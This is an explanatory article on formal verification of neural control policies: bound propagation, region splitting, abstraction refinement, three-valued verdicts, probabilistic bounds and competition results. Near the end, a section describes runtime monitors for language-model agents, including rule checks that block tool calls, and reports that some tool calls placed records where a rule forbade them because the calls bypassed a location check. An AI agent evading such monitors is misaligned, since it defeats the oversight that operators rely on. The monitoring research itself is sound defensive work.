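Checking a neural certificate takes a lot of computation when the network is large, particularly in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound how fast V changes. This rate depends on the network's gradient as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear bounds used for network outputs to gradients.

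The gradient is a product of terms from each layer, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. The method replaces each product ab with linear bounds. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, so

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

For example, if a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 4, then ab ≥ 3a + b − 3. At a = 2 and b = 4, the bound gives 7, while the real product is 8. If the bounds satisfy the barrier conditions in every region, the barrier is valid. If they fail in a region, the barrier may still be valid, so the tool splits that region and computes tighter bounds. In experiments, the method verified larger networks than earlier tools that solve the exact nonlinear conditions.

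What it verifies is a *control* barrier function, B, which is at least 0 in the region that the system should not leave. At every state in that region, *some* permitted action must satisfy

(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it must not fall at the boundary, where it is 0.

This establishes that safe control is possible. Even with a valid barrier, a trained policy could choose a different action at the boundary and leave the region. To prove that a particular policy is safe, the verifier must use the policy's own action in the inequality instead of the best available one. Alternatively, an engineer can add a safety filter, which Vertovec and colleagues mention as an application. The filter replaces any action that would violate the inequality, and the proof then covers the policy and filter together.

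### Certificates for nested properties

Certificates can also prove formulas that combine temporal operators, if the conditions on V match the formula. Suppose again that V is bounded below.

- For "always eventually over the pad", V must fall by at least ε at every step that begins away from the pad. It may rise by any amount while the craft is over the pad. No stretch away from the pad can then last forever.
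- For "eventually always over the pad", V must never rise, and must fall by at least ε at every step that begins away from the pad. The craft can then be away from the pad at only finitely many steps.

The general method translates the negation of the LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the path step by step and visits certain marked states infinitely often only if the path violates the formula. A certificate for the closed loop and automaton together must never increase, and must decrease by at least ε at every visit to a marked state. The visits must therefore stop, which proves the formula.

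*Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains neural networks to serve as certificates for LTL formulas, but it verifies hardware designs rather than learned policies. Established methods can take days even on a small circuit module, so engineers often settle for a bounded check. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* continues this work and notes that IC3, a leading algorithm for proving unbounded safety, falls short on liveness.

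In both papers, the neural network serves as the proof, and the system is not a learned policy. If the system also contains a trained policy, the verifier has to analyze two networks at once, as Marabou did for docking. Although those networks had only 20 and 30 neurons per layer, a single certificate covered starting positions no more than 3 m away in each direction.

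## What can be done after an Unknown?

An engineer who gets an Unknown should first find its cause, because a remedy for one cause may not fix another. For example, running interval bounds for longer only produces the same loose box.

| Cause | Usual sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The over-approximation is too coarse | the tool finishes, but its bounds cross the limit | splitting the input region, tighter bounds, exact solving |
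| The search depth is too small | the tool reaches its last step with neither a violation nor a proof | a greater depth, or a search for an invariant or a k-induction proof |
| Time or memory ran out | the log ends in a timeout or a memory error | a smaller or simpler problem, or a larger budget |
| The tool cannot handle the network or the environment | the tool stops before the search begins | an approximation of the model, or another tool |

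The terms in a tool's log can be misleading. Amir and colleagues give their solver the negation of the property, so "SAT" (short for "satisfiable") means it found a violation. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) uses "SAT" for the opposite result, a policy that always meets its specification.

Changing the verification method resolved an Unknown about Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses the resolution of streamed video. When downloads are slow and the viewer's buffer is small, Pensieve should lower the resolution before the download finishes. Amir and colleagues' first tool could search only a limited number of steps, and it neither proved nor refuted this property. Their second tool, whiRL 2.0, proved it by k-induction in about 20 minutes, assuming that each 4-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to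 download.

If a tool cannot handle part of a model, such as the sines in the pendulum's physics, an engineer can approximate that part. A verdict of True for the approximate model applies to the original only if the approximate model contains every behaviour of the original. One way to ensure this is to add a margin at least as large as the approximation error.

### Replaying the suspected path

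The remedy that needs the least computation is to replay the suspected counterexample in an ordinary simulation. A solver often returns a starting state and, for each step, an action and a response from the environment. The engineer starts the concrete model in that state, uses the real network to select the actions, and applies the listed responses wherever the model permits them. If the resulting path violates the property, the verdict is False, even if the network's actions differ from those the solver listed.

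If the replayed path satisfies the property, the verdict remains Unknown. Bound propagation returns a box instead of a path, but an engineer can simulate from the corners of the starting region. This takes almost no time and may reveal a violation.

### Splitting the input region

Bounds are usually tighter on a small region than on a large one. A verifier can therefore divide the input region, compute bounds for each piece, and keep dividing the pieces that remain undecided. The whole region is True if every piece is True, and False if any piece that contains a real input is False.

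Suppose a cart is at a position x between −1 and 1 m, and a small policy pushes it towards the centre:

a = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

x′ = x + ½a

The action a always equals −x, so the next position x′ is exactly x/2. The property that x′ is within 0.6 m of the centre is true because x′ is never more than 0.5 m away. Interval bounds put each ReLU between 0 and 1, a between −1 and 1, and x′ between −1.5 and 1.5, so they can't prove the property and the verdict is Unknown.

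Cutting the region at 0 helps because ReLU(−x) is 0 everywhere on the right half. For a piece from l to u on that half, the interval bounds on x′ are l − u/2 and u − l/2. The verifier halves each undecided piece:

| Piece | Bounds on x′ | Within 0.6 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | Unknown |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.5 | True |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 | Unknown |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.125 to 0.5 | True |
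| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.625 | Unknown |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.3125 to 0.5 | True |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.5625 | True |

The four True pieces cover the right half. The left half is its mirror image, so eight pieces in total prove the property. On each piece, the upper bound exceeds the real maximum by half the piece's width, so halving a piece halves the error.

Splitting can also prove a violation. If the limit is 0.4 m, the piece from 0.9375 to 1 gives bounds of about 0.44 and 0.53, so every position in that piece violates the property. One simulation from x = 1 would have given the same verdict with far less work.

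Eight pieces are enough for one variable, but cutting each of cart-pole's four variables into eight gives 4,096 pieces. For the 30 inputs of Aurora, the internet controller from earlier sections, the same division gives about 10²⁷. Tools therefore use heuristics to choose where to cut, but Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verifier calls is still exponential in the worst case.

In a closed loop, a verifier has to use smaller pieces for longer runs. The box around the rotating point from an earlier section grew 1,024 times as wide in 20 steps. To keep each final box no wider than the original square, a verifier that computes a new box at every step would have to cut the square into 1,024 parts along each coordinate, which makes about a million pieces.

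The same method can map where a policy takes a particular action. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a layer to the network whose output is negative where the policy chooses the action and positive where it does not. They split each region until the bounds on this output have the same sign or the pieces reach a chosen precision. Pieces that reach that precision with bounds on both sides of zero remain undecided.

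An unfinished run can still be useful because it shows which parts of the input region are safe. ProVe, a 2021 tool that Mazouni and colleagues describe, splits the region until it can determine which action the policy takes in each piece, and reports what percentage of the region violates the property. The pieces are independent, so many processors can check them at once.

### Bounds first, exact solving second

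Splitting the cart's region at 0 also fixed the sign of each ReLU's input on each half. The network is therefore linear on each half, so an exact solver would find the true maximum of 0.5 m without further splits.

Hosseini and colleagues call this idea "adaptive splitting", though their description involves no division of the input region. Their tool first propagates bounds through time. Wherever the bounds show that a ReLU's input has only one sign, it replaces that ReLU with 0 or with its input. It then passes the smaller problem to an exact solver. If bounds settled 600 of the 640 switches in the earlier example, the solver would face at most 2⁴⁰ settings, about a trillion, instead of 2⁶⁴⁰.

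Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on a lunar-lander policy with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They checked whether the lander's tilt is below 6, 9 or 18 degrees after exactly t steps. They compared the method with two earlier methods: RNSVerify (2019), which unrolls the recurrent network into a long network without memory, and the exact method that Hosseini and Lomuscio published in 2023.

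| Step | Tilt limit | RNSVerify | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6° | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 5 | 9° | 7,972 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| 5 | 18° | 8,295 s | 84 s | 56 s |
| 10 | 6° | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |
| 10 | 9° | over 10,000 s | 2,241 s | 553 s |
| 10 | 18° | over 10,000 s | 1,784 s | 453 s |

The 2023 method is the same exact solver without the bounds, so the last two columns show how much the bounds help. The bounds make the tool about 1.5 times as fast at step 5 and 3.5 to 4 times as fast at step 10. The paper claims a speed-up of "around an order of magnitude" at larger steps, but its own figures show a speed-up never much more than fourfold on the instances that needed exact solving.

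Bounds alone settled seven of the 30 instances, each in 0.2 seconds or less. At step 3, the paper marks only the 6-degree limit as settled by bounds, which is puzzling. Bounds that prove the tilt is below 6 degrees also prove it is below 9 and 18, yet the tool spent about 14 seconds on each of those limits. A False verdict at 6 degrees would explain this if the box lay entirely beyond 6 degrees and extended past 18, but the published bounds algorithm can return only True or Unknown.

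### Falling back to the original model

Simplifying the model can make a proof much faster. When whiRL 2.0 proves a property without some of the input fields, the proof also holds for the original model. If the attempt fails, the tool tries the original model, and only the time spent on the first attempt is lost.

Amir and colleagues used this on DeepRM, a policy that assigns computing jobs to a cluster. At each step, DeepRM can start one of five queued jobs or wait. It should wait when no processors or memory are free, but earlier work had found cases in which it does not. Amir and colleagues let the resource-use inputs take any value from empty to full. Within seconds, they proved that if all the queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always assigns a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting. Waiting is therefore never its most probable action with such a queue, even when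 the cluster is full, so the earlier counterexamples were not rare exceptions.

### Refining the abstraction

Instead of going back to the full model, a verifier can add detail only where the simplified model went wrong. This method is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), and it works in a loop:

1. Look for a path to an unsafe state in the simplified model. If there is none, return True.
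2. Check whether the path is real. If it is, return False.
3. Otherwise, add a distinction that rules out the spurious path, and repeat.

The four-state system from an earlier section alternates between states 0 and 1, while the unreachable state 2 can lead to the bad state 3. If the simplified model merges the safe states 0, 1 and 2, it contains a path from the start to state 3, because state 2 can step to state 3. The real system starts in state 0 and can't take that step, so the verifier separates state 2 from states 0 and 1. The new model has no path from the start to state 3, so the verdict is True.

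Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) applied this kind of simplified model to learned policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A *predicate* is a linear condition on the state, such as "x is at most y". All states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. One abstract state can lead to another if the policy takes at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second. Checking for such a transition involves a single decision, so it needs one copy of the network, whereas a bounded search needs a copy for every step.

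The tool also runs faster tests before exact ones. It first checks whether the step would be possible if the policy were ignored. It then includes the network but treats whole-number variables as real numbers, so that it can use the neural-network verifier Marabou. If this looser problem has no solution, the step is impossible. If Marabou returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, the tool can divide the problem into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and try again.

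In this first version, the user had to supply the predicates, and the running time depended heavily on how many there were. With too few, each abstract state covers a large region and the network checks are slow, but the number of abstract states grows exponentially as predicates are added.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates with CEGAR. They found that a path can be spurious because of the policy's decisions, even if the environment would allow every step. Suppose an abstract state contains the cart positions 6 to 9, and the suspected path needs a push to the right. The step seems possible because the policy pushes right at 9, but the real cart arrives at 6, where the policy pushes left. One of their methods adds predicates that separate 6 from every other position. The other, *witness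 splitting*, adds "x is less than 9", which separates 6 from 9.

The tool was tested on 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and delivering packages. Each policy had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per problem, witness splitting proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The longest proof took 11.7 hours, so a longer time limit might settle some of the rest.

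The network's size does not fully explain the running time. With four blocks and layers of 64 neurons, one proof took 82 seconds. The proof for a policy of the same size that also considered the cost of each move took almost seven hours.

The researchers also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. None of its methods proved any policy safe, but between them they found all six violations, each of which took at most four steps. nuXmv was about 10 to 20 times as fast as witness splitting on three of the six, but witness splitting was faster by a similar factor or more on the package-delivery policies.

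Later versions of the method handle more kinds of policy. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) adds policies that choose only among the actions possible in the current state, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* adds policies made of decision trees.

The latest version, from *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), covers environments with known probabilities, such as the chance that a block falls onto the table. It computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state, and stops when they are at most 0.05 apart. It finished on 16 of 32 modified benchmark problems within the same time and memory limits. For one four-block policy, it put the probability between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. On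 ten of the unfinished problems, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1.

### Searching for a violation

Testing can settle an Unknown if the property is false. A tester doesn't need an over-approximation or access to the network's weights, only a way to run the policy in its environment. Mazouni and colleagues review several methods that choose the runs more cleverly than random simulation:

- **Genetic algorithms** keep a population of test cases, combine and alter them, run the policy on each one, and keep the most promising for the next round.
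- **Bayesian optimization** fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the environment settings most likely to violate the property.

If a search for violations finds a violating path that the verified model permits, the verdict becomes False; otherwise it remains Unknown, however many runs the search made. Since nuXmv sometimes found violations much faster than predicate abstraction, it makes sense to run such a search alongside the proof attempt.

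The test must also check the property in question. DeepRoad, another tool in the review, changes the weather in road images and tests whether a driving network's output changes. A different output reveals inconsistent behaviour, but it does not show that the car would ever leave the road.

### When refinement never ends

Refinement can continue forever even on a simple property that holds. In the splitting example, suppose the limit is exactly 0.5 m. The property holds because a cart at 1 m moves to 0.5 m. But the upper bound is too high by half the piece's width, so the piece that ends at 1 always has an upper bound above 0.5. No number of splits will prove the property with interval bounds, although exact solving proves it at once. In practice, a tool stops at a minimum piece size or a time limit and returns Unknown.

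Predicate refinement must end when the number of states is finite. Vinzent and colleagues prove this for their 2023 method by showing that each round separates at least two real states that were previously merged. Refinement may still take far too long, because even ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

This argument fails for real-valued states. Suppose a cart doubles its distance from the centre at every step and must always stay less than 1 m away. If it starts exactly at the centre, it never moves, so the property is true. But if the simplified model merges all the safe positions, it contains a path to 1 m, because a cart at 0.5 m would get there in one step. Separating the positions from 0.5 m outwards leaves a two-step path from 0.25 m, then a three-step path from 0.125 m, and so on. Each refinement removes one spurious path and leaves a longer one. The invariant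 "the cart is at the centre" would end the process immediately, but these refinements never produce it.

If verification runs out of time, an engineer can try to prove a weaker property or train a policy that is easier to verify, as Mandal and colleagues did for their spacecraft. The verdict for the original policy and property remains Unknown either way.

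## How do three-valued verdicts combine across formulas, running time and probabilities?

Most requirements have several parts, such as "stay upright and land by step 20", and a tool may return a separate verdict on each part. An engineer can safely combine these verdicts using the usual rules of three-valued logic if they describe a single path, but the same rules can give wrong answers about a policy as a whole.

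### One path with missing facts

Suppose a sensor sometimes fails and leaves gaps in a lander's log. Some statements about the recorded path are then True, some are False, and the rest are Unknown. The standard rules for combining these values come from the logician Stephen Cole Kleene's "strong" three-valued logic. "Not" swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged. The table gives the rules for "and" and "or", which don't depend on the order of φ and ψ.

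| φ | ψ | φ and ψ | φ or ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False |

An Unknown part does not always make the result Unknown. "Unknown and False" is False because the missing fact cannot rescue the conjunction.

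A bounded temporal formula is a finite combination of "and", "or" and "not", so the same rules evaluate it. Suppose the log covers three steps:

| Step | Upright | Landed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | False |
| 1 | Unknown | False |
| 2 | True | True |

"Lands within 2 steps" evaluates to "False or False or True", which is True. "Stays upright until it lands, within 2 steps" has one case for each possible landing step. The cases for steps 0 and 1 are False because the craft had not landed by then. The case for step 2 is "True and Unknown and True", because the craft was upright at step 0 and landed at step 2, but the log doesn't show whether it was upright at step 1. This case is Unknown, so the whole formula is Unknown. If the log showed the craft on its side at step 0, the formula would be False despite the gap at step 1.

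### Checking every completion

On a single path, Kleene's rules never produce a wrong True or a wrong False, but they sometimes produce Unknown when the answer is certain. For example, let p be "the craft was upright at step 1", and suppose the sensor recorded nothing at that step. Then p and "not p" are both Unknown, so the rules make "p or not p" Unknown too, although it is true whatever the sensor would have recorded. The rules ignore the fact that both parts depend on p, much as interval bounds ignore the dependence between two neurons with the same inputs.

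As a result, two formulas with the same meaning can get different values. "Upright with the engine on, or upright with the engine off" means the same as "upright". If the log shows that the craft was upright but has no engine reading, the longer formula is Unknown and the shorter one is True.

A sharper method considers every *completion* of the path, that is, every way to fill in the missing facts. The formula is True if it holds in all completions, False if it fails in all of them, and Unknown only if it holds in some and fails in others. Glenn Bruns and Patrice Godefroid proposed this method in 2000 for partial models, which leave out some facts about the states.

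The drawback is the amount of computation. Twenty missing facts have more than a million completions, and although good algorithms avoid listing them all, the problem remains hard. If every fact is missing, finding a completion that satisfies the formula is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete even without temporal operators. Bruns and Godefroid showed that evaluating a formula on a partial model by Kleene's rules takes only two ordinary model-checking runs, so it makes sense to try the rules first and consider completions only if the result is Unknown.

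### Verdicts on a whole policy

For a policy, True means that every path satisfies the formula, while False means that at least one path violates it. Kleene's rules do not account for this difference. The table assumes that the closed loop has at least one path.

| Verdicts on the parts | Formula | Kleene's rules | What actually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| both True | φ and ψ | True | True |
| at least one False | φ and ψ | False | False |
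| at least one True | φ or ψ | True | True |
| both False | φ or ψ | False | Unknown |
| φ True | not φ | False | False |
| φ False | not φ | True | Unknown |

Kleene's rule for "and" works because a path that violates either part also violates the conjunction. The rule for "or" can give the wrong verdict because different paths may violate the two parts. Suppose a robot must be to the left or right of a post at step 10 to avoid hitting it, and it passes on the left on some paths and on the right on others. "Left at step 10" and "right at step 10" are both False because some paths violate each, so Kleene's rule makes "left or right at step 10" False and rejects the robot. The correct verdict is True because the robot avoids the post on every path.

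The rule for "not" can produce a wrong True, which is more dangerous. It turns the False verdict on "left at step 10" into True for "not left at step 10", although the robot is on the left on some paths. The same error would occur with the two-path lander from the first section, which satisfies neither "eventually lands" nor its negation.

A tool can avoid both errors by searching for a single path that violates the whole formula. If it must combine verdicts on parts, it should first move every "not" inwards until each one applies only to a single inequality, so that "not always p" becomes "eventually not p". It can then combine True verdicts freely, but it must report Unknown when both parts of an "or" are False.

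This affects the two bounded algorithms by Hosseini and colleagues. Both check one linear inequality at one step, on the grounds that every bounded formula is a combination of such checks. That is not enough for the robot and the post, but it is enough for their lander property, since "the tilt is within 6 degrees" is an "and" of two inequalities, one for each direction.

The same idea underlies their Lemma 3, which they state without proof. According to the lemma, if it is decidable whether a system S satisfies φ and whether it satisfies ψ, then it is also decidable whether S satisfies each of "φ and ψ", "φ or ψ" and "not φ". This is trivially true for one fixed system, because some program prints the right answer. For a family of systems, the claim about "and" is correct, but the claims about "or" and "not" are not.

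A counterexample uses the closed loops that simulate Turing machines, adding to each a second starting state from which it stays idle forever. Each system then has two paths, one that runs its machine and one that stays idle. Let φ be "the machine eventually halts" and ψ be "always idle".

- Every system in the family fails φ, because the machine never halts on the idle path.
- Every system fails ψ, because the other path is not idle.

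A program that always returns False therefore decides both φ and ψ. But a system satisfies "φ or ψ" exactly when its machine halts, and "not φ" exactly when its machine never halts. No program can decide either of these for the whole family. The paper cites this lemma for its theorem that bounded properties are decidable, but the theorem holds without it, as explained earlier.

### A run still in progress

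A *runtime monitor* watches a single run as it happens. It has the beginning of a path, and what is missing is the whole future. In 2006 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart introduced a three-valued semantics for this situation, which considers every possible continuation of the run. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, adopt it for monitoring language models, with these verdicts:

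- **Satisfied**: every continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Violated**: every continuation violates it.
- **Not violated or satisfied yet**: some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

Which verdicts are possible depends on the formula. In the table, p is a statement that can be true or false at any step.

| Formula | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
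| always p | yes, as soon as p fails | never |
| eventually p | never | yes, as soon as p holds |
| always eventually p | never | never |

The first two rows follow the same pattern as bounded checks. "Always eventually over the pad" stays undecided however long the monitor runs, because the craft could still return to the pad infinitely often or never again.

"Not yet" differs from a verifier's Unknown because it exactly describes the run so far. Further steps may change it, but more computing time will not. A better proof method might resolve a verifier's Unknown without the policy taking any steps.

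A verifier and a runtime monitor can give different verdicts on the same policy. A verifier may have proved that a lander always stays upright while the monitor still reports "not yet" on every flight, because the monitor considers continuations that the policy could never produce. The monitor's "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts each apply only to one run, but a single violating run is enough to make the verdict on the policy False if the verified model permits that run.

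Assumptions about the system can reduce the number of undecided verdicts. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the run comes from a finite Markov chain, where the next state is random and depends only on the current one. The monitor finds the chains that make the observed run most likely, then calculates the probability under those chains that the run satisfies the formula. On every run, it gives the verdict "?" only finitely many times, even for "always eventually p". However, it infers its definite verdicts from the states seen so far, and a new state later in the run can overturn them.

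### Rewriting the formula as the run proceeds

After each step, Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC, rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy, rather than listing continuations. For example, if the rule is "eventually pick up the package, and later put it down", only "eventually put it down" remains once the agent has picked up the package. If the formula reduces to True or False, the monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated".

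The paper says a user with several rules can monitor each one separately or join them with "and", and the two approaches can give different verdicts. Suppose the security team adds the rule "never send an external email" and the sales team adds "eventually send an external email". At the start, each rule on its own is "not violated or satisfied yet". But no continuation satisfies both, so under the three-valued semantics their conjunction is already violated.

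Joining the rules may not reveal the conflict. The joint formula rewrites to itself while the agent sends no external email, so a monitor that reports a conflict only when the formula becomes False stays undecided. Finding the contradiction requires a satisfiability check, as it does for completions of a partly known path. The paper's soundness theorem still holds because it covers only the definite verdicts.

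### Monitoring language-model agents

A language model's output is text, so a monitor must first determine which statements, such as "the customer has confirmed payment", are true at each step. In TRAC, a separate component called a labeller does this, and the soundness theorem assumes that it makes no mistakes. In the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, the labeller was a language model. This worked better than asking language models to find violations directly, and even small labelling models with TRAC outperformed the largest models working alone. But if the labeller misses a payment confirmation, TRAC can report a definite violation that never happened.

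*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks an agent's calls to tools such as search engines. Before each call, the system adds the proposed call to the record so far and blocks it only if the extended record would definitely violate a rule. It waits until the run ends to judge rules such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", because by then no continuations remain and every rule is either satisfied or violated.

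Ending the run also changes what some formulas mean. "Always eventually p" requires p to keep recurring forever on an infinite run, but on a finite run it is true exactly when p holds at the last step, because "eventually p" must still be true there.

A monitor's evidence may also be uncertain. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. "Presumably" means that the verdict comes from a heuristic. In one scenario, an agent plans a flight under a protective medical marking, but the cargo list mentions ammunition in its free text only. A simple search for cue words finds the mention, so the verdict is "presumably violated".

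The system checks locations, the order of events and the meaning of text separately, then takes the most serious of the three verdicts. This combines the checks with a logical "and" on a single run, so it avoids the problems of combining verdicts on a whole policy. The user chooses whether to block presumed violations or only definite ones. Blocking both stopped every attack in the main tests without blocking any harmless run. But in another experiment, three tools placed records where a rule forbade them, because their calls bypassed the location check.

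All the rules in this system concern the past or the present, so the monitor can judge each one immediately. Kekatos and colleagues point out that for a rule about the future, such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", the monitor would have to record separately whether the run has settled the rule and how reliable the evidence is.

### Probabilities against a limit

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Requiring every path to be safe may then be too strict, since a very unlikely sequence of actions could cause a crash. An engineer can instead require the probability of failure within k steps to be at most some limit, such as 0.05, so one failing path no longer necessarily makes the verdict False.

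A verifier often cannot compute the exact probability, but it may be able to prove a lower and an upper bound.

| Bounds on the failure probability | Verdict for a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.04 | True: even the upper bound is within the limit |
| 0.06 to 0.09 | False: even the lower bound exceeds the limit |
| 0.03 to 0.08 | Unknown: the real probability could be on either side |

The bounds usually change with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step, a policy that has not yet failed has a probability between 0.01 and 0.02 of failing. The probability of failure within k steps is then between 1 − 0.99ᵏ and 1 − 0.98ᵏ. For 2 steps the bounds are about 0.020 and 0.040, so the verdict is True. For 3 steps they are about 0.030 and 0.059, so the verdict is Unknown. For 6 steps they are about 0.059 and 0.114, so the verdict is False. Over unlimited time, the policy fails with probability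 1.

Loose bounds can be enough for a verdict if the limit lies outside them. On some unfinished problems, Vinzent and colleagues reached probability bounds of 0.1 and 1, which leave a limit of 0.5 undecided but show that a limit of 0.05 is exceeded.

Joining two True verdicts with "and" does not prove that the total risk is within a limit, even if each separate risk is. Suppose a cart-pole policy drops the pole with probability 0.04 and runs off the track with probability 0.03. Each risk is within a limit of 0.05, but the probability that at least one happens can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.07, depending on how often both happen in the same run.

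### How interval models produce the bounds

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents an early method for neural policies that choose actions probabilistically. The method groups similar states into abstract states and bounds the probability of each action in each group. For example, the policy might push left with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a finite model whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. The method then takes the worst choice at every step to find the highest probability of failure within k steps.

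This is a guaranteed upper bound on the real failure probability, so the method can prove that a policy is within the limit but not that it exceeds the limit. The method also computes a lower value, but Bacci and Parker warn that this is not necessarily a lower bound on the failure probability. One reason is that the calculation can place the system in the most dangerous part of a group when it is really in a safer part. Another is that it counts a whole group as failing if any state in it is a failure. So if the upper bound is above the limit, the verdict is Unknown, and the tool can split the groups to tighten the bound.

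Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid intervals in environments with finitely many states. Their tool queries the policy in every state the policy can reach and builds a model with exact transition probabilities. The network's size matters much less because the tool never analyses its internal structure. But the policy must have no memory, and the number of states can still be large.

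The tool includes every action with a probability above zero. In a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, the probability of ever hitting a falling object was 1 with all these actions included, but 0 when the analysis kept only the most probable action in each state. An action that the policy rarely chooses can be almost certain to happen at some point in an unlimited run.

### Certain bounds and statistical confidence

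Bacci and Parker's upper bound is certain to hold for their model, which specifies exactly how the environment responds to each action. If an engineer has only samples of the environment's behaviour, the bounds hold with a stated *confidence*, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

If a policy's failure probability were above 0.05, for example, the chance of 59 independent test runs without a failure would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. After 59 such runs, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.05. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes 135 runs without a failure, and no number of runs makes the claim certain.

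In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) build an interval model from recorded states, the actions taken in them and the states that followed. They also need a limit on how much the next state can change when the state or action changes slightly. They use the data and this limit to calculate statistical bounds on the probability of moving from one region to another. The method covers properties with or without a time limit, but it designs a new controller rather than verifying an existing network.

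Its guarantee contains two probabilities. With ρ = 0.95 and β = 0.01, the controller succeeds in at least 95% of runs, and there is at most a 1% chance that the data were misleading enough to make this claim false. The guarantee also fails if the assumed limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes is wrong.

A confidence interval applies only to the kinds of runs in the sample. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed 123 recorded runs in which an agent did harmless tasks. Its temporal rules flagged 36 of them, or 29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. This supports a rate above 20% but leaves open whether it is above 30%. The rate varied by type of task, from 11.1% for travel to 79.2% for banking, so an agent that worked only in banking would probably trigger alarms at a rate far above the overall interval.

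The rules required approval before risky actions, but the recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action it classed as risky. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not fix this problem.

When a proof relies on many statistical bounds, their chances of error add up. If each of 100 bounds holds with 99.9% confidence, the confidence that all of them hold together may be as low as 90%. If the failure probability must be at most 0.05, a verdict of True that depends on all 100 bounds has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, even if the calculated upper bound on that probability is far below 0.05.

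## How often do tools answer Unknown, and how reliable are True and False?

The best evidence comes from annual competitions, in which several tools attempt the same problems. In 2026 the strongest tool left 6% of problems about single decisions undecided. Closed-loop problems use much smaller networks, and two of the 23 in that year's competition remained unsolved by every tool as originally posed.

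### Single decisions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) mostly tests tools on a single evaluation of a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, up from 16 benchmarks the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams.

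The people who proposed each benchmark set its time limits. A tool had 20 seconds for each sentence-classification problem, 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, and an average of 20 minutes for each problem on VGGNet-16, a large image classifier. The table shows seven of the tools.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 208 (6%) | 1 |
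| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 (8%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 (21%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 642 (19%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,382 (41%) | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,596 (47%) | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,808 (54%) | 14 |

"Undecided" is the remainder, so it includes timeouts, crashes and problems that a team did not enter. "Penalised" covers wrong verdicts and claimed violations with a missing or invalid counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a violation, tries linear bounds and then stops, still settled 46% of the problems.

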